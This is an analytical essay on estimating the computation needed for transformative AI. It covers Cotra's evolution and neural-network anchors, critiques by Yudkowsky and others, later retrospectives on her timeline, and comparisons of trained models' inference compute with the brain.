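Yudkowsky replies to his 2006 poster that machines and evolution use computation too differently for the comparison to help. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers will have 20 watts available. This is a good objection to treating evolution's total as the amount AI requires. It is weaker against treating the total as a ceiling, which requires only that engineers could repeat what evolution did if other methods failed.

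### Cotra's calculation

Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by the number of animals alive at any moment and the computation each one performs:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP.

She dates the first nervous systems to about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, so without her rounding the total would be nearly 2 × 10^41, a small difference for an estimate this rough.

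The other two numbers are for nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive today. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so 10^4 FLOP/s is a little more than one operation per synapse per second.

Small animals such as nematodes and insects account for most of the sum. Today's seven billion people perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the nematodes' 10^25, but the human population became this large only very recently. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of people before farming at under ten million, whose brains would have performed a thousandth as much computation as the nematodes. Even if 100 billion people have ever lived, for 10^9 seconds each, their brains would have performed 10^35 FLOP in total, a millionth of Cotra's total. Insects may contribute as much as nematodes, since Shulman and Bostrom's deliberately high count gives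 them more neurons.

The evolution total therefore depends heavily on how closely a simulation has to follow a worm's neurons, and hardly at all on the speed of the human brain, which was the main uncertainty in the lifetime total. A nematode of the best-studied species has 302 neurons. Shulman and Bostrom give 1.2 million FLOP/s for an electrically realistic model of one neuron. At that rate, each worm would require 36,000 times as much computation as Cotra assumes, and the total would rise to about 4 × 10^45 FLOP.

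Cotra calls her typical animal the "average ancestor", but most of the animals in the sum were not our ancestors. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the last ancestor that humans shared with octopuses and nematodes lived at least 560 million years ago. Nematodes have been on a separate branch for nearly the whole period. Including them makes sense if all animal life was one large search that could have produced intelligence on any branch. Counting only the species on the human line would give a much smaller number.

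Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives the anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but the figure in Cotra's report is 10^41 FLOP.

### An estimate from sunlight

Ahuja and Schmidt looked for a limit that didn't depend on counting animals in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 mentorship project. They started from the forecaster Ege Erdil's idea of treating the Earth as a computer powered by the sun. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At the temperature of deep space, Erdil's figure of 4 × 10^24 joules a year would be enough to erase 10^47 bits a year.

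Erdil reduced this by about 11 powers of ten because one FLOP takes hundreds of erasures, living things operate far from the physical limit, most sunlight contributes nothing to evolution, and the Earth is about a hundred times warmer than space. That left 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the energy that people use to think. They reasoned that an average joule of sunlight must have produced less computation than a joule of human food. This gave an upper bound of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's estimate, when they used the energy consumption of the whole body, and 6 × 10^40 when they used only the brain's. Their best guesses were much lower, at roughly 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

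The method they describe gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP, about two million times their upper bound, and their written explanation does not account for the difference. The total is Erdil's budget over a billion years, 4 × 10^33 joules, multiplied by 10^13 FLOP per joule. That rate is based on a human body, which uses about 100 joules a second while its brain performs 10^15 operations a second.

A simpler calculation also shows that the bound is below what sunlight allows. Spread over a billion years, 2 × 10^40 FLOP is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP/s. People alive today perform over ten times as much computation per second with the same sunlight. Ahuja and Schmidt posted the work as an unpolished draft, and it gives little reason to lower Cotra's figure.

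| Source | What the estimate starts from | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Internet poster, about 2006, as Yudkowsky recalls | All brains before modern humans | About 10^43 operations |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 10^25 neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, with the low end corrected |
| Cotra | 10^21 nematode-like animals for 600 million years | 10^41 FLOP |
| Erdil, as reported by Ahuja and Schmidt | Sunlight and the physical limit, with deductions | 10^45 FLOP |
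| Ahuja and Schmidt | Sunlight and the efficiency of the human body | At most 2 × 10^40 FLOP |

### The cost of a world

Forecasters mostly use the evolution total as an upper bound. Natural selection produced human intelligence without aiming at it, so engineers who pursue it deliberately should need no more computation. Cotra thought there was about a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. However, the total is a true upper bound only if rerunning evolution with that much computation would produce human-level intelligence again.

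The estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only nervous systems. A simulated worm also needs things to sense, eat and flee from, and these must be simulated too. Ahuja and Schmidt collect several estimates of how much computation this would take. Running the hardware recommended for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere would take about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible compared with the computation estimated for nervous systems.

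But one game world could not hold 10^21 animals. Giving each worm its own world as detailed as Minecraft, at 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, would raise the total to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. Simulating one world for all of them would take much less compute. Doubling Cotra's compute estimate would provide 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for every square metre of the Earth's surface, enough for a crude physical simulation but not for one that follows every molecule. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that a true upper bound requires simulating molecules, which, according to Ahuja and Schmidt, brings the total to 10^60 FLOP.

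Shulman and Bostrom considered demands like this too pessimistic. The best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be a close copy of nature, and AI programs already learn in simple games and abstract mathematical worlds. A good test might also measure an animal's abilities with far less computation than its brain performs in a lifetime. All of this is plausible, but as Ahuja and Schmidt noticed when they tried to design a minimal environment, the estimate would then rest on a guess about what would have been enough for evolution, rather than on what it used.

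### Hidden luck

The other gap in the argument is that people can observe only a planet where intelligence evolved. Suppose intelligence evolves on one in a million planets like Earth. Anyone rerunning evolution should then expect to need a million attempts, using 10^47 FLOP in total. Yet the inhabitants of the one successful planet would see the same kind of history as we do.

Shulman and Bostrom examine two ways of reasoning about whether our existence shows that intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like themselves exist. This strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, but almost regardless of the evidence, which many people find hard to accept. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers. Since every evolved observer comes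 from a planet where evolution produced intelligence, our existence is not evidence of how likely that was, and we need other evidence to estimate it.

Some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve comes from abilities that evolved more than once. Octopuses, crows and elephants developed sophisticated learning and memory on branches separate from ours, starting from a tiny wormlike ancestor with a primitive nervous system. We would be here to observe evolution even if only our own lineage had become intelligent, so these other cases are evidence that such abilities are not extremely hard to evolve. But nervous systems arose only once, and no other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so evolving either one could have taken extraordinary luck.

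The timing of evolution provides more evidence. Hanson, the economist who questioned Moravec in 1998, compared evolution to picking a series of locks by trial and error within an hour, when we hear only about the people who succeed. In successful attempts, the hard locks all appear to take about the same time, however hard they really are, and about that much time is left at the end. Earth may have 1.1 billion habitable years left out of roughly 5.6 billion, which suggests that evolution had only a few hard steps. If there were seven, the chance of finishing them all in the first 80% of the available time would be 0.8^7, or about 21%.

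This makes it very unlikely that there were hundreds of lucky steps, and unlikely that more than one occurred in the six million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees. It doesn't limit how improbable each step was. Using a later model of Hanson's, Erdil estimated that luck could raise the anchor by up to a factor of a million. He also argued that the anchor might need no increase if the abilities that matter for AI all appeared within the last ten million years, since hard steps in that model are typically about 300 million years apart.

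### What engineers can save

A forecaster can weigh these omissions against evolution's inefficiencies. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much natural selection went into traits unrelated to intelligence, such as defences against parasites, and that the same fatal mutations keep recurring. Intelligence also uses energy and slows growth, so selection may not favour it in a dangerous environment. Cotra adds that population size depends on how many animals the environment can feed, which is probably far more than an efficient search needs. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, and engineers could test for intelligence directly.

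Nobody knows how much computation this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say that the saving might be 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten. Those savings would reduce Cotra's figure to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP, and the last is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-1. Since this upper bound might be 25 powers of ten too high, it is little help in forecasting when machine intelligence will arrive.

Gradient descent further reduces the compute needed. A mutation changes a genome at random, and the only feedback is whether the animal survives and reproduces. Backpropagation shows which way to change every parameter, and takes about three times as much compute as running the network once. Getting the same information by testing one parameter at a time would require running GPT-3 about 175 billion times. Ahuja and Schmidt report that the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn gave the evolution anchor a weight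 of only 3%, compared with Cotra's 10%, because evolutionary search is so inefficient. But gradient descent does not design the network or choose what to train it on, so researchers still have to work these out by trial and error.

Existing AI systems are the best evidence that engineers can do better than evolution. Cotra noted that training AlphaStar took less computation than all animals together perform in one second. If computation were only as productive for engineers as for evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. GPT-6 Astra, which can write software, was trained with about as much computation as evolution performed in 100 seconds, assuming a rate of 10^25 FLOP/s for evolution.

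Developers had help that evolution did not, because their models learn from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved. Anyone training a model can use such text, so it does reduce the computation they need. Engineers therefore very likely need less than 10^41 FLOP, although that number is not a strict upper bound. This conclusion is based mostly on experience with trained models, and it would be much the same if evolution's total were 10^45 FLOP.

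If the total were instead the requirement, as the poster of 2006 believed, AI would indeed be far off. Training compute would have to grow fivefold a year for 20 years to get from GPT-6 Astra to 10^41 FLOP. If spending on a training run kept growing at its recent rate of 3.5-fold a year, it would increase by a factor of tens of billions over that time.

### What pretraining resembles

The lifetime and evolution totals are so far apart that a forecaster has to decide which process a training run is supposed to replace. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that "Pretraining is our crappy evolution." He argues that nobody is going to rerun evolution, but developers do have vast numbers of internet documents, which contain enough information to adjust billions of parameters so that later training doesn't have to start from scratch. He expects finetuning and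 reinforcement learning to follow, on tasks more like the right ones.

On this view, pretraining gives a network a substitute for the inborn expectations that may help babies learn. Hsu thought he saw the effect of such expectations in his own children.

Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* calls evolution a "bad analogy" for AI training. Each generation of animals performs many billions of steps of learning, but most of what the animals learn is lost when they die, and natural selection changes only the genes that the next generation inherits. Training changes a network's parameters directly, as experience changes the connections in a brain, so in this respect it is more like a lifetime of learning than like evolution. Byrnes's defence of the lifetime anchor relies on a similar distinction between what an animal inherits and what it learns.

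These views conflict less than they seem to, because Karpathy is comparing what evolution and pretraining provide, while Pope is comparing how they work. Pretraining gives a model a lot of knowledge before it starts its eventual tasks, as evolution does for a newborn. But pretraining stores far more information in the model than evolution put into the genome. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, more than 450 times the size of the human genome. According to Palermo, Baum thought the genome's useful content might be only 10 megabytes.

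If pretraining gives a network what evolution gave the brain, the lifetime total is too low for a network that starts from random parameters. But pretraining may need less than 10^41 FLOP, because a model can learn from the many discoveries people have written down without repeating the evolutionary search that produced their brains. The forecaster then has no biological estimate of pretraining compute and can apply the lifetime anchor only to the learning that comes afterwards.

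If training is more like a lifetime, the natural starting point for estimating training compute is 10^24 FLOP, adjusted for how inefficiently current models learn. Evolution then corresponds to the work of the researchers who invent networks and training methods. Evolution's total computation would be a reasonable guess at the compute needed for a training run only if the developer had neither human data nor a good learning algorithm and had to search for a mind from scratch.

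## The neural network anchors: from brain speed to training cost

Cotra put 65% of her weight on three neural network anchors, which draw on what developers had learned by 2020 about how much computation it took to train networks of different sizes. The lifetime and evolution totals leave this out. The neural network anchors start from the brain's operations per second, which Moravec had treated as the speed a computer had to reach. Cotra used this figure to estimate how big a network would have to be and how much computation its training would take.

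Her formula is

training compute = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It is also the length of one training example, so each example requires more computation when the horizon is longer.

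### From operations to parameters

Cotra multiplies Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain by ten because she expects the network designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain. F is therefore 10^16 FLOP per subjective second.

To get from F to P, she estimates how many FLOP a network performs per parameter per second. Most networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, and she thinks a model working at human speed would need between 0.1 and 10 forward passes a second. For comparison, a synapse passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, people read about four words a second, and a fighter pilot can react in about a tenth of a second.

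Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with Cotra's F could have from 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She expects researchers to aim for the lower part of this range because a model with fewer parameters needs less data. Her central estimate is 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses.

She uses an exponent α of about 0.8 for the number of examples, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs 6.3 times as many examples. This exponent falls between those in the rules from Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues. The brain's speed enters her formula twice, through F and P, so if Carlsmith's estimate of that speed is ten times too low, her training total is about 63 times too low.

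### Waiting for feedback

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered any value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, a range of about eight orders of magnitude. The estimate of total training compute rises in direct proportion to the horizon length.

Some useful work has a short horizon. To automate customer service calls, a developer could train a model on internet text, then on transcripts of calls, then on customers' ratings. A call lasts a few minutes, but the effective horizon is probably shorter, because much of what the model has to learn is how to write sensible English, and it gets feedback on that after each token. Cotra thought models trained this way could probably do more than 5% of the paid work people did in 2020, or make it much more efficient.

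She doubted that this would be enough to transform the economy. A model that could do so would have to learn unfamiliar jobs about as fast as a person does, and gradient descent is far slower. Developers might therefore need meta-learning, training a model until it develops its own, faster way of learning. Natural selection did something similar for animals, and each trial took about a generation to show results. By analogy, a developer might have to watch two similar models for months or years of subjective time to tell which learns better.

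Cotra used this idea to explain why nobody had yet trained a model to master a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model somewhere between a bee and a mouse in size, with an F of 10^11 and 3 × 10^9 parameters. With K at 1,700, the formula gives

10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 = about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, too much for a model that plays games. OpenAI used about as much computation to train GPT-4, released in 2023, but on a different task.

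Developers may be able to shorten the horizon. They can reward a model immediately for behaviour whose benefits come later, as parents do when they praise children for brushing their teeth. They can also have a model reason through a long problem in short steps, then train it to reach the same conclusion directly. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches in much this way. Some skills also carry over from short tasks to long ones. For example, a model that has learned the rules of addition can add numbers longer than any in its training data.

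Long-term skills may also matter less than they seem to. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program learned to play it well with a horizon of about two minutes. Its fast, precise fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

A real training run would mix short and long examples, and its average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra tried a simple model in which a fixed share of the data goes to training the shortest behaviours, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes with a share of 80% and 4.4 years with a share of 20%.

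She dealt with this uncertainty by dividing the range into three, which is why there are three neural network anchors.

| Anchor | Horizon length | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Not used | 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
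| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Not used | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | Not used | More than any anchor implies | 10% |

All the medians assume the methods of 2020, and they are less precise than they look. Cotra combined probability distributions, so her medians need not equal the product of her central estimates, and the difference can be large. With K = 1,700 and a horizon of 32 seconds, the middle of the short range, the formula gives 2 × 10^32 FLOP, twenty times her short-horizon median. Epoch AI's summary gives a different figure for that median, 10^32 FLOP.

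She gave the medium horizon the most weight because a model that can learn from hours or days of work should be able to do much more valuable things than one that can learn only from minutes of it. She also thought it plausible that developers could cut a natural horizon of several months by two or three powers of ten, but less plausible that they could cut it by five or six.

The genome anchor keeps the brain's runtime compute and a horizon of years, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into large brains, a much smaller search than one through all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a network, since it would have to do millions of operations with each parameter every second. She found the anchor more useful for guessing how much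 of a large network's training needs a long horizon. Even so, if learning to learn involved so few parameters, training a model to master new video games should have cost only two or three million dollars, and nobody had managed it.

### A brain-sized network with 2022 data

The scaling rule from Hoffmann and colleagues allows a simpler calculation with a horizon of a single token. The following is an illustration and not Cotra's own estimate. Suppose that a network needs 10^15 FLOP to process one token, as much as the brain performs in a second. Running a network takes 2N FLOP per token, and the rule calls for 20 tokens per parameter, so

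N = 10^15 / 2 = 5 × 10^14 parameters

D = 20 × N = 10^16 tokens

training compute = 6 × N × D = 3 × 10^31 FLOP.

This is 30 million times the raw lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP, although both calculations assume the same brain. At one token a second, 10^16 tokens would take ten million lifetimes to read, and the backward pass triples the computation. So nearly all of the gap comes from the amount of experience. A forecaster's choice between the two anchors mostly depends on whether they expect machines to keep needing so much more data than people do.

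The estimate depends on how many tokens count as a second of thought. If 10^15 FLOP covers three tokens, about what a person reads in a second, the network has a third as many parameters and needs a third as much data, so the total falls to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Uncertainty about the brain's compute matters even more. Carlsmith's plausible range gives totals from 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^35 FLOP, and the low end is only about three times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

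A developer would also need enough training data. Qwen3-1.7B trained on 36 trillion tokens, an unusually large number for a small model, and the brain-sized network would need nearly 280 times as many.

### From a requirement to a date

Cotra next estimated when somebody could afford each amount of computation. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years, and that spending on a single training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Her forecast therefore relied partly on rising budgets, whereas Moravec's had relied on a brain's worth of computing becoming cheap.

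Combining these trends with her weights gave an 8% chance that the computation for a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in the 10% of cases where every anchor was too low.

Two years later, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and come to think that short-horizon training might be enough. AI had also improved faster than she expected.

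### Comparing computation with electricity

Yudkowsky's dialogue, published the year after Cotra's report, attacks her method rather than any particular number. He applies the 20-watt comparison, which he also uses against the evolution total, to her neural network anchors. Chips and neurons obviously use electricity differently, and he argues that they use computation just as differently. In his view, matching them on computation seems more reasonable than matching them on electricity only because people know so little about how a brain or a future AI uses computation, and this ignorance doesn't justify the match.

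The comparison with electricity is not quite fair to Cotra. Researchers have measured how language models improve with training compute over many powers of ten, and they have no similar curve for electricity, except insofar as electricity powers computation. These measurements are a good reason to extrapolate training compute, but Yudkowsky's objection still applies because they give no reason to expect AI to become transformative when training compute reaches a number derived from the brain.

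Yudkowsky's other main argument is that the computation AI requires depends on how much its builders know. To predict when AI will arrive, a forecaster has to know how fast hardware is improving, how fast knowledge is growing, and how much hardware is needed at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a reliable graph. Cotra allowed for growing knowledge by halving the required computation every two to three years, but Yudkowsky thought a steady reduction misrepresented how the field advances. At that rate, AI researchers would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so they should have been able to reproduce any achievement of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and 50 times the computation. He found this implausible because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers.

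For people who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky suggests tracking how the computation required for machine intelligence moves between two anchors, the computation evolution used to invent brains and the computation needed to run a single brain. Someone in 1960 with an unlimited computer and no idea how minds work might have had to repeat evolution's search. Yudkowsky estimates that gradient descent has since moved the requirement about ten orders of magnitude toward the second anchor. Because knowledge rarely disappears, he expects the requirement to keep falling, which would make any estimate based on current methods too high.

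This spectrum runs from a brain's computation, which is a rate, to evolution's, which is a total, so a forecaster has to decide how long the brain runs to put both on one scale. If it runs for a lifetime, the spectrum extends from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP and includes all of Cotra's neural network medians. But the spectrum doesn't specify how fast progress moves along it, so it gives a direction but no date. Yudkowsky himself calls it "nothing but a clever argument" for people who will not give up biological anchors.

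He illustrated the drift with mixture-of-experts models, though he doubted that they would prove useful. Developers now build large models such as Trinity Large this way, so his general expectation of methods that need less compute was sounder than his guess about this particular method.

### Bounds on the date

Cotra's defenders accept many of these criticisms. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky doubts that developers will create transformative AI through one enormous run of trial and error on long tasks. He expects many narrower systems to improve gradually, helped by new designs and by data from people using them. Cotra's model also leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, such as the difficulty of setting up good training tasks, whereas a climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature. Karnofsky therefore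 doesn't read her median as the most likely year.

Karnofsky uses Cotra's projections to judge which dates for transformative AI would be surprising. By 2060, according to the projections, developers could afford to train a model ten times the size of a human brain, even on tasks that take a huge amount of computation to attempt once. They would also have had 40 years to find a cheaper method. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if nobody had built transformative AI by then. He estimated the chance that someone will have built it at no less than 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

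This argument holds only if the expensive method works. Yudkowsky suspected it would not. He guessed that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. In that case, being able to afford the computation would put no limit on the date of machine intelligence. Developers have since gone well past GPT-4, but they changed their designs and added a great deal of reinforcement learning, so they haven't tested his exact claim. Their progress still makes it more plausible that some descendant of the 2020 methods would work with enough computation.

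In the dialogue, the imagined OpenPhil points out a tension in Yudkowsky's position. If Cotra's method might fail no matter how much compute is used, her date could as easily be too early as too late, yet he insists that it is too late. Yudkowsky grants that the objection has some force and separates the two claims. He says that he learns almost nothing about dates from the calculation, and that her date looks too late to him because of his own view of AI, which he holds for other reasons.

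Karnofsky's reading makes the method less open to the charge of false precision, but it also limits what the method can do. If developers can afford a costly route in 2060, they may find a cheaper one sooner, and the calculation cannot be used to estimate how much sooner. Karnofsky also had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%. He based that judgement partly on his view that a completely new approach was unlikely to appear within 15 years, which he did not derive from estimates based on the brain.

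### The growth rate

By February 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible. Most people in the debate were naming dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He attributed Cotra's error to her estimate of how fast AI developers would gain effective compute, which is the number of operations they can afford multiplied by how much better they have become at using them.

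His figures come from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who checked the assumptions of Tom Davidson's 2023 model against Epoch AI's data. Davidson had extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up its own development.

| | Growth per year, as forecast | Growth per year, according to Crox |
|---|---|---|
| Computation available for a training run | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
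| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap. The error compounds, so after six years, effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year is about 700 times higher than it would be at 3.6-fold. The gap may be even larger, because Epoch AI estimates that training compute alone has grown fivefold a year for leading language models.

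Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Hernandez and Brown retrained image classifiers from different years until each one matched AlexNet. The computation needed fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers had been able to work directly on this one narrow benchmark. According to Alexander, later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Even if Cotra had used the 16-month figure without adjustment, effective compute in her model would have grown only about 4.7-fold a year.

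Alexander thinks the choice of anchors mattered much less. If Cotra had kept only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, her forecast would hardly have changed. Errors in the compute requirement also matter less when compute grows quickly. A requirement a thousand times higher delays the date by more than five years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, but by less than three years if it grows 10.7-fold.

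If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, matching GPT-6 Astra's training with 2020 methods would take about 7 × 10^29 FLOP. If this 2020-equivalent compute grows 10.7-fold a year, developers would reach Cotra's short-horizon median about a year after that model, her medium-horizon median after four and a half years, and her long-horizon median after eight. These estimates assume that budgets keep growing at the recent pace and that the algorithmic gains measured so far also apply to whatever a transformative model has to learn.

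Crox's new growth rates moved the date for full automation of the economy in Davidson's model from about 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, he also had to revise the estimate of how much AI research current systems can automate. Alexander, who attributes the whole shift to the growth rates, finds it encouraging that so few corrections produce a forecast in line with current opinion. But all of these forecasts could be wrong, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the brain was the right place to start.

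Alexander's case against the short-horizon anchor is weaker, because he treats the horizon as the length of a task, whereas Cotra defines it as the wait for feedback during training. He concludes that a horizon of seconds is ruled out because models can already do tasks of that length and are not yet transformative. By early 2026, measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showed models completing tasks that would take a person nearly a day. These models learned mostly by predicting the next token, so skills learned over short horizons evidently carry over to longer tasks. This makes Cotra's short-horizon anchor more credible, as she had begun to think by 2022.

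Other critics objected more to the model's structure. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the result of Cotra's elaborate calculation depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, the AI safety researcher who gave the evolution anchor only 3%, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for important growth rates. If she had allowed for a wide range of rates, her chance for 2030 would probably have been higher than 8%.

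A harsher verdict than Alexander's is also defensible. Since about 2024, developers have improved their models' results by letting them compute for longer before they answer. Cotra's model has no variable for this, and Yudkowsky had said that a new way of turning computation into ability would upset such forecasts. Alexander considers the change real but too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. Still, Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, even though deep learning got further than he thought it would.

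Some newer forecasts still compare required and available computation, as Cotra did, but no longer base the requirement on biology. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when AI will be so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The group estimates the effective compute this requires by extrapolating from METR's measurements of the coding tasks that existing models can complete.

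## What trained models cost to run, compared with a brain

The brain-speed forecasts assumed that a machine would need roughly a brain's operations per second to do a brain's work. Trained models offer a way to check this, because the number of parameters a model uses for each token determines most of the computation needed to run it.

### Models at human speed

GPT-3 performs two operations per token for each of its 175 billion parameters:

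2 × (1.75 × 10^11) = 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

To compare this with a brain, we also need a speed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts human thinking at around 380 words a minute, a little over eight tokens a second. At ten tokens a second, GPT-3 needs

(3.5 × 10^11) × 10 = 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

That is about 300 times less than Carlsmith's 10^15 for the brain, and 30 times less than Moravec's 10^14.

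GPT-3 was weak by current standards, but some much better models need even less computation per token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, came close to the leading models of the time on popular benchmarks, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026). It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. DeepSeek's largest V4 model uses 49 billion per token.

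| Model | Active parameters | FLOP per token | FLOP/s at ten tokens a second | How far below 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 3.5 × 10^11 | 3.5 × 10^12 | About 300 times |
| GPT-5 (2025), Epoch AI's estimate | 50 to 300 billion | 1 to 6 × 10^11 | 1 to 6 × 10^12 | 170 to 1,000 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 9.8 × 10^10 | 9.8 × 10^11 | About 1,000 times |
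| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 2.1 × 10^11 | 2.1 × 10^12 | About 480 times |

Training compute, by contrast, rose. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion training tokens for the Pro model. By the 6ND rule, training it took about 10^25 FLOP, some 30 times GPT-3's total, yet running it takes less than a third of GPT-3's computation per token.

Closed models may be larger, but their training compute limits how large they can sensibly be. Grok 4's training compute would support at most 2 trillion active parameters at Chinchilla's ratio. A model of that size would need 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s to generate ten tokens a second, which is one twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain but four times the 10^13 FLOP/s that Moravec gave in 1988.

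### Memory and shared machines

These figures count only arithmetic, and Carlsmith warned that memory can limit a computer more. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an updated K3 of the same size, take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter. At ten tokens a second, the model uses about 2 million MIPS and 1.4 million megabytes of memory, close to the one megabyte per MIPS that Moravec considered normal for a computer.

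Modern AI hardware has far more computing speed relative to its memory. An Nvidia GB200 rack, which links 72 chips, can perform 7.2 × 10^17 four-bit operations a second and has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory. That is over 50,000 MIPS per megabyte. One copy of a model working at human speed would leave nearly all of the rack's arithmetic capacity unused.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes such a rack running Kimi K2.6, an earlier model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the chips have to read them from memory before calculating with them. Reading all of them takes nearly a millisecond. In that time the rack could do about 10,000 times as much arithmetic as a single token requires.

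Operators therefore use batching, in which the rack reads the parameters once to produce the next token for hundreds of users. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Epoch AI calculates that larger batches stop helping at around 870 users, when arithmetic becomes the limit. Each user also needs a separate cache of intermediate results from the text so far, and the chips have to read that cache for every new token.

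After adjusting for inefficiencies measured on real hardware, Epoch AI estimates that a rack produces about 400,000 output tokens a second. That is enough for 40,000 copies writing ten tokens a second each. Dividing the rack's peak speed among them gives

(7.2 × 10^17) / 40,000 = 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s per copy.

This is 28 times what the rule of two operations per parameter predicts for K2.6. Most of the difference comes from reading, since each copy reads eight tokens for every one it writes. The rest comes from attention and idle hardware. Even so, each copy takes up only about 1/55 of the computing speed that Carlsmith assigns to the brain.

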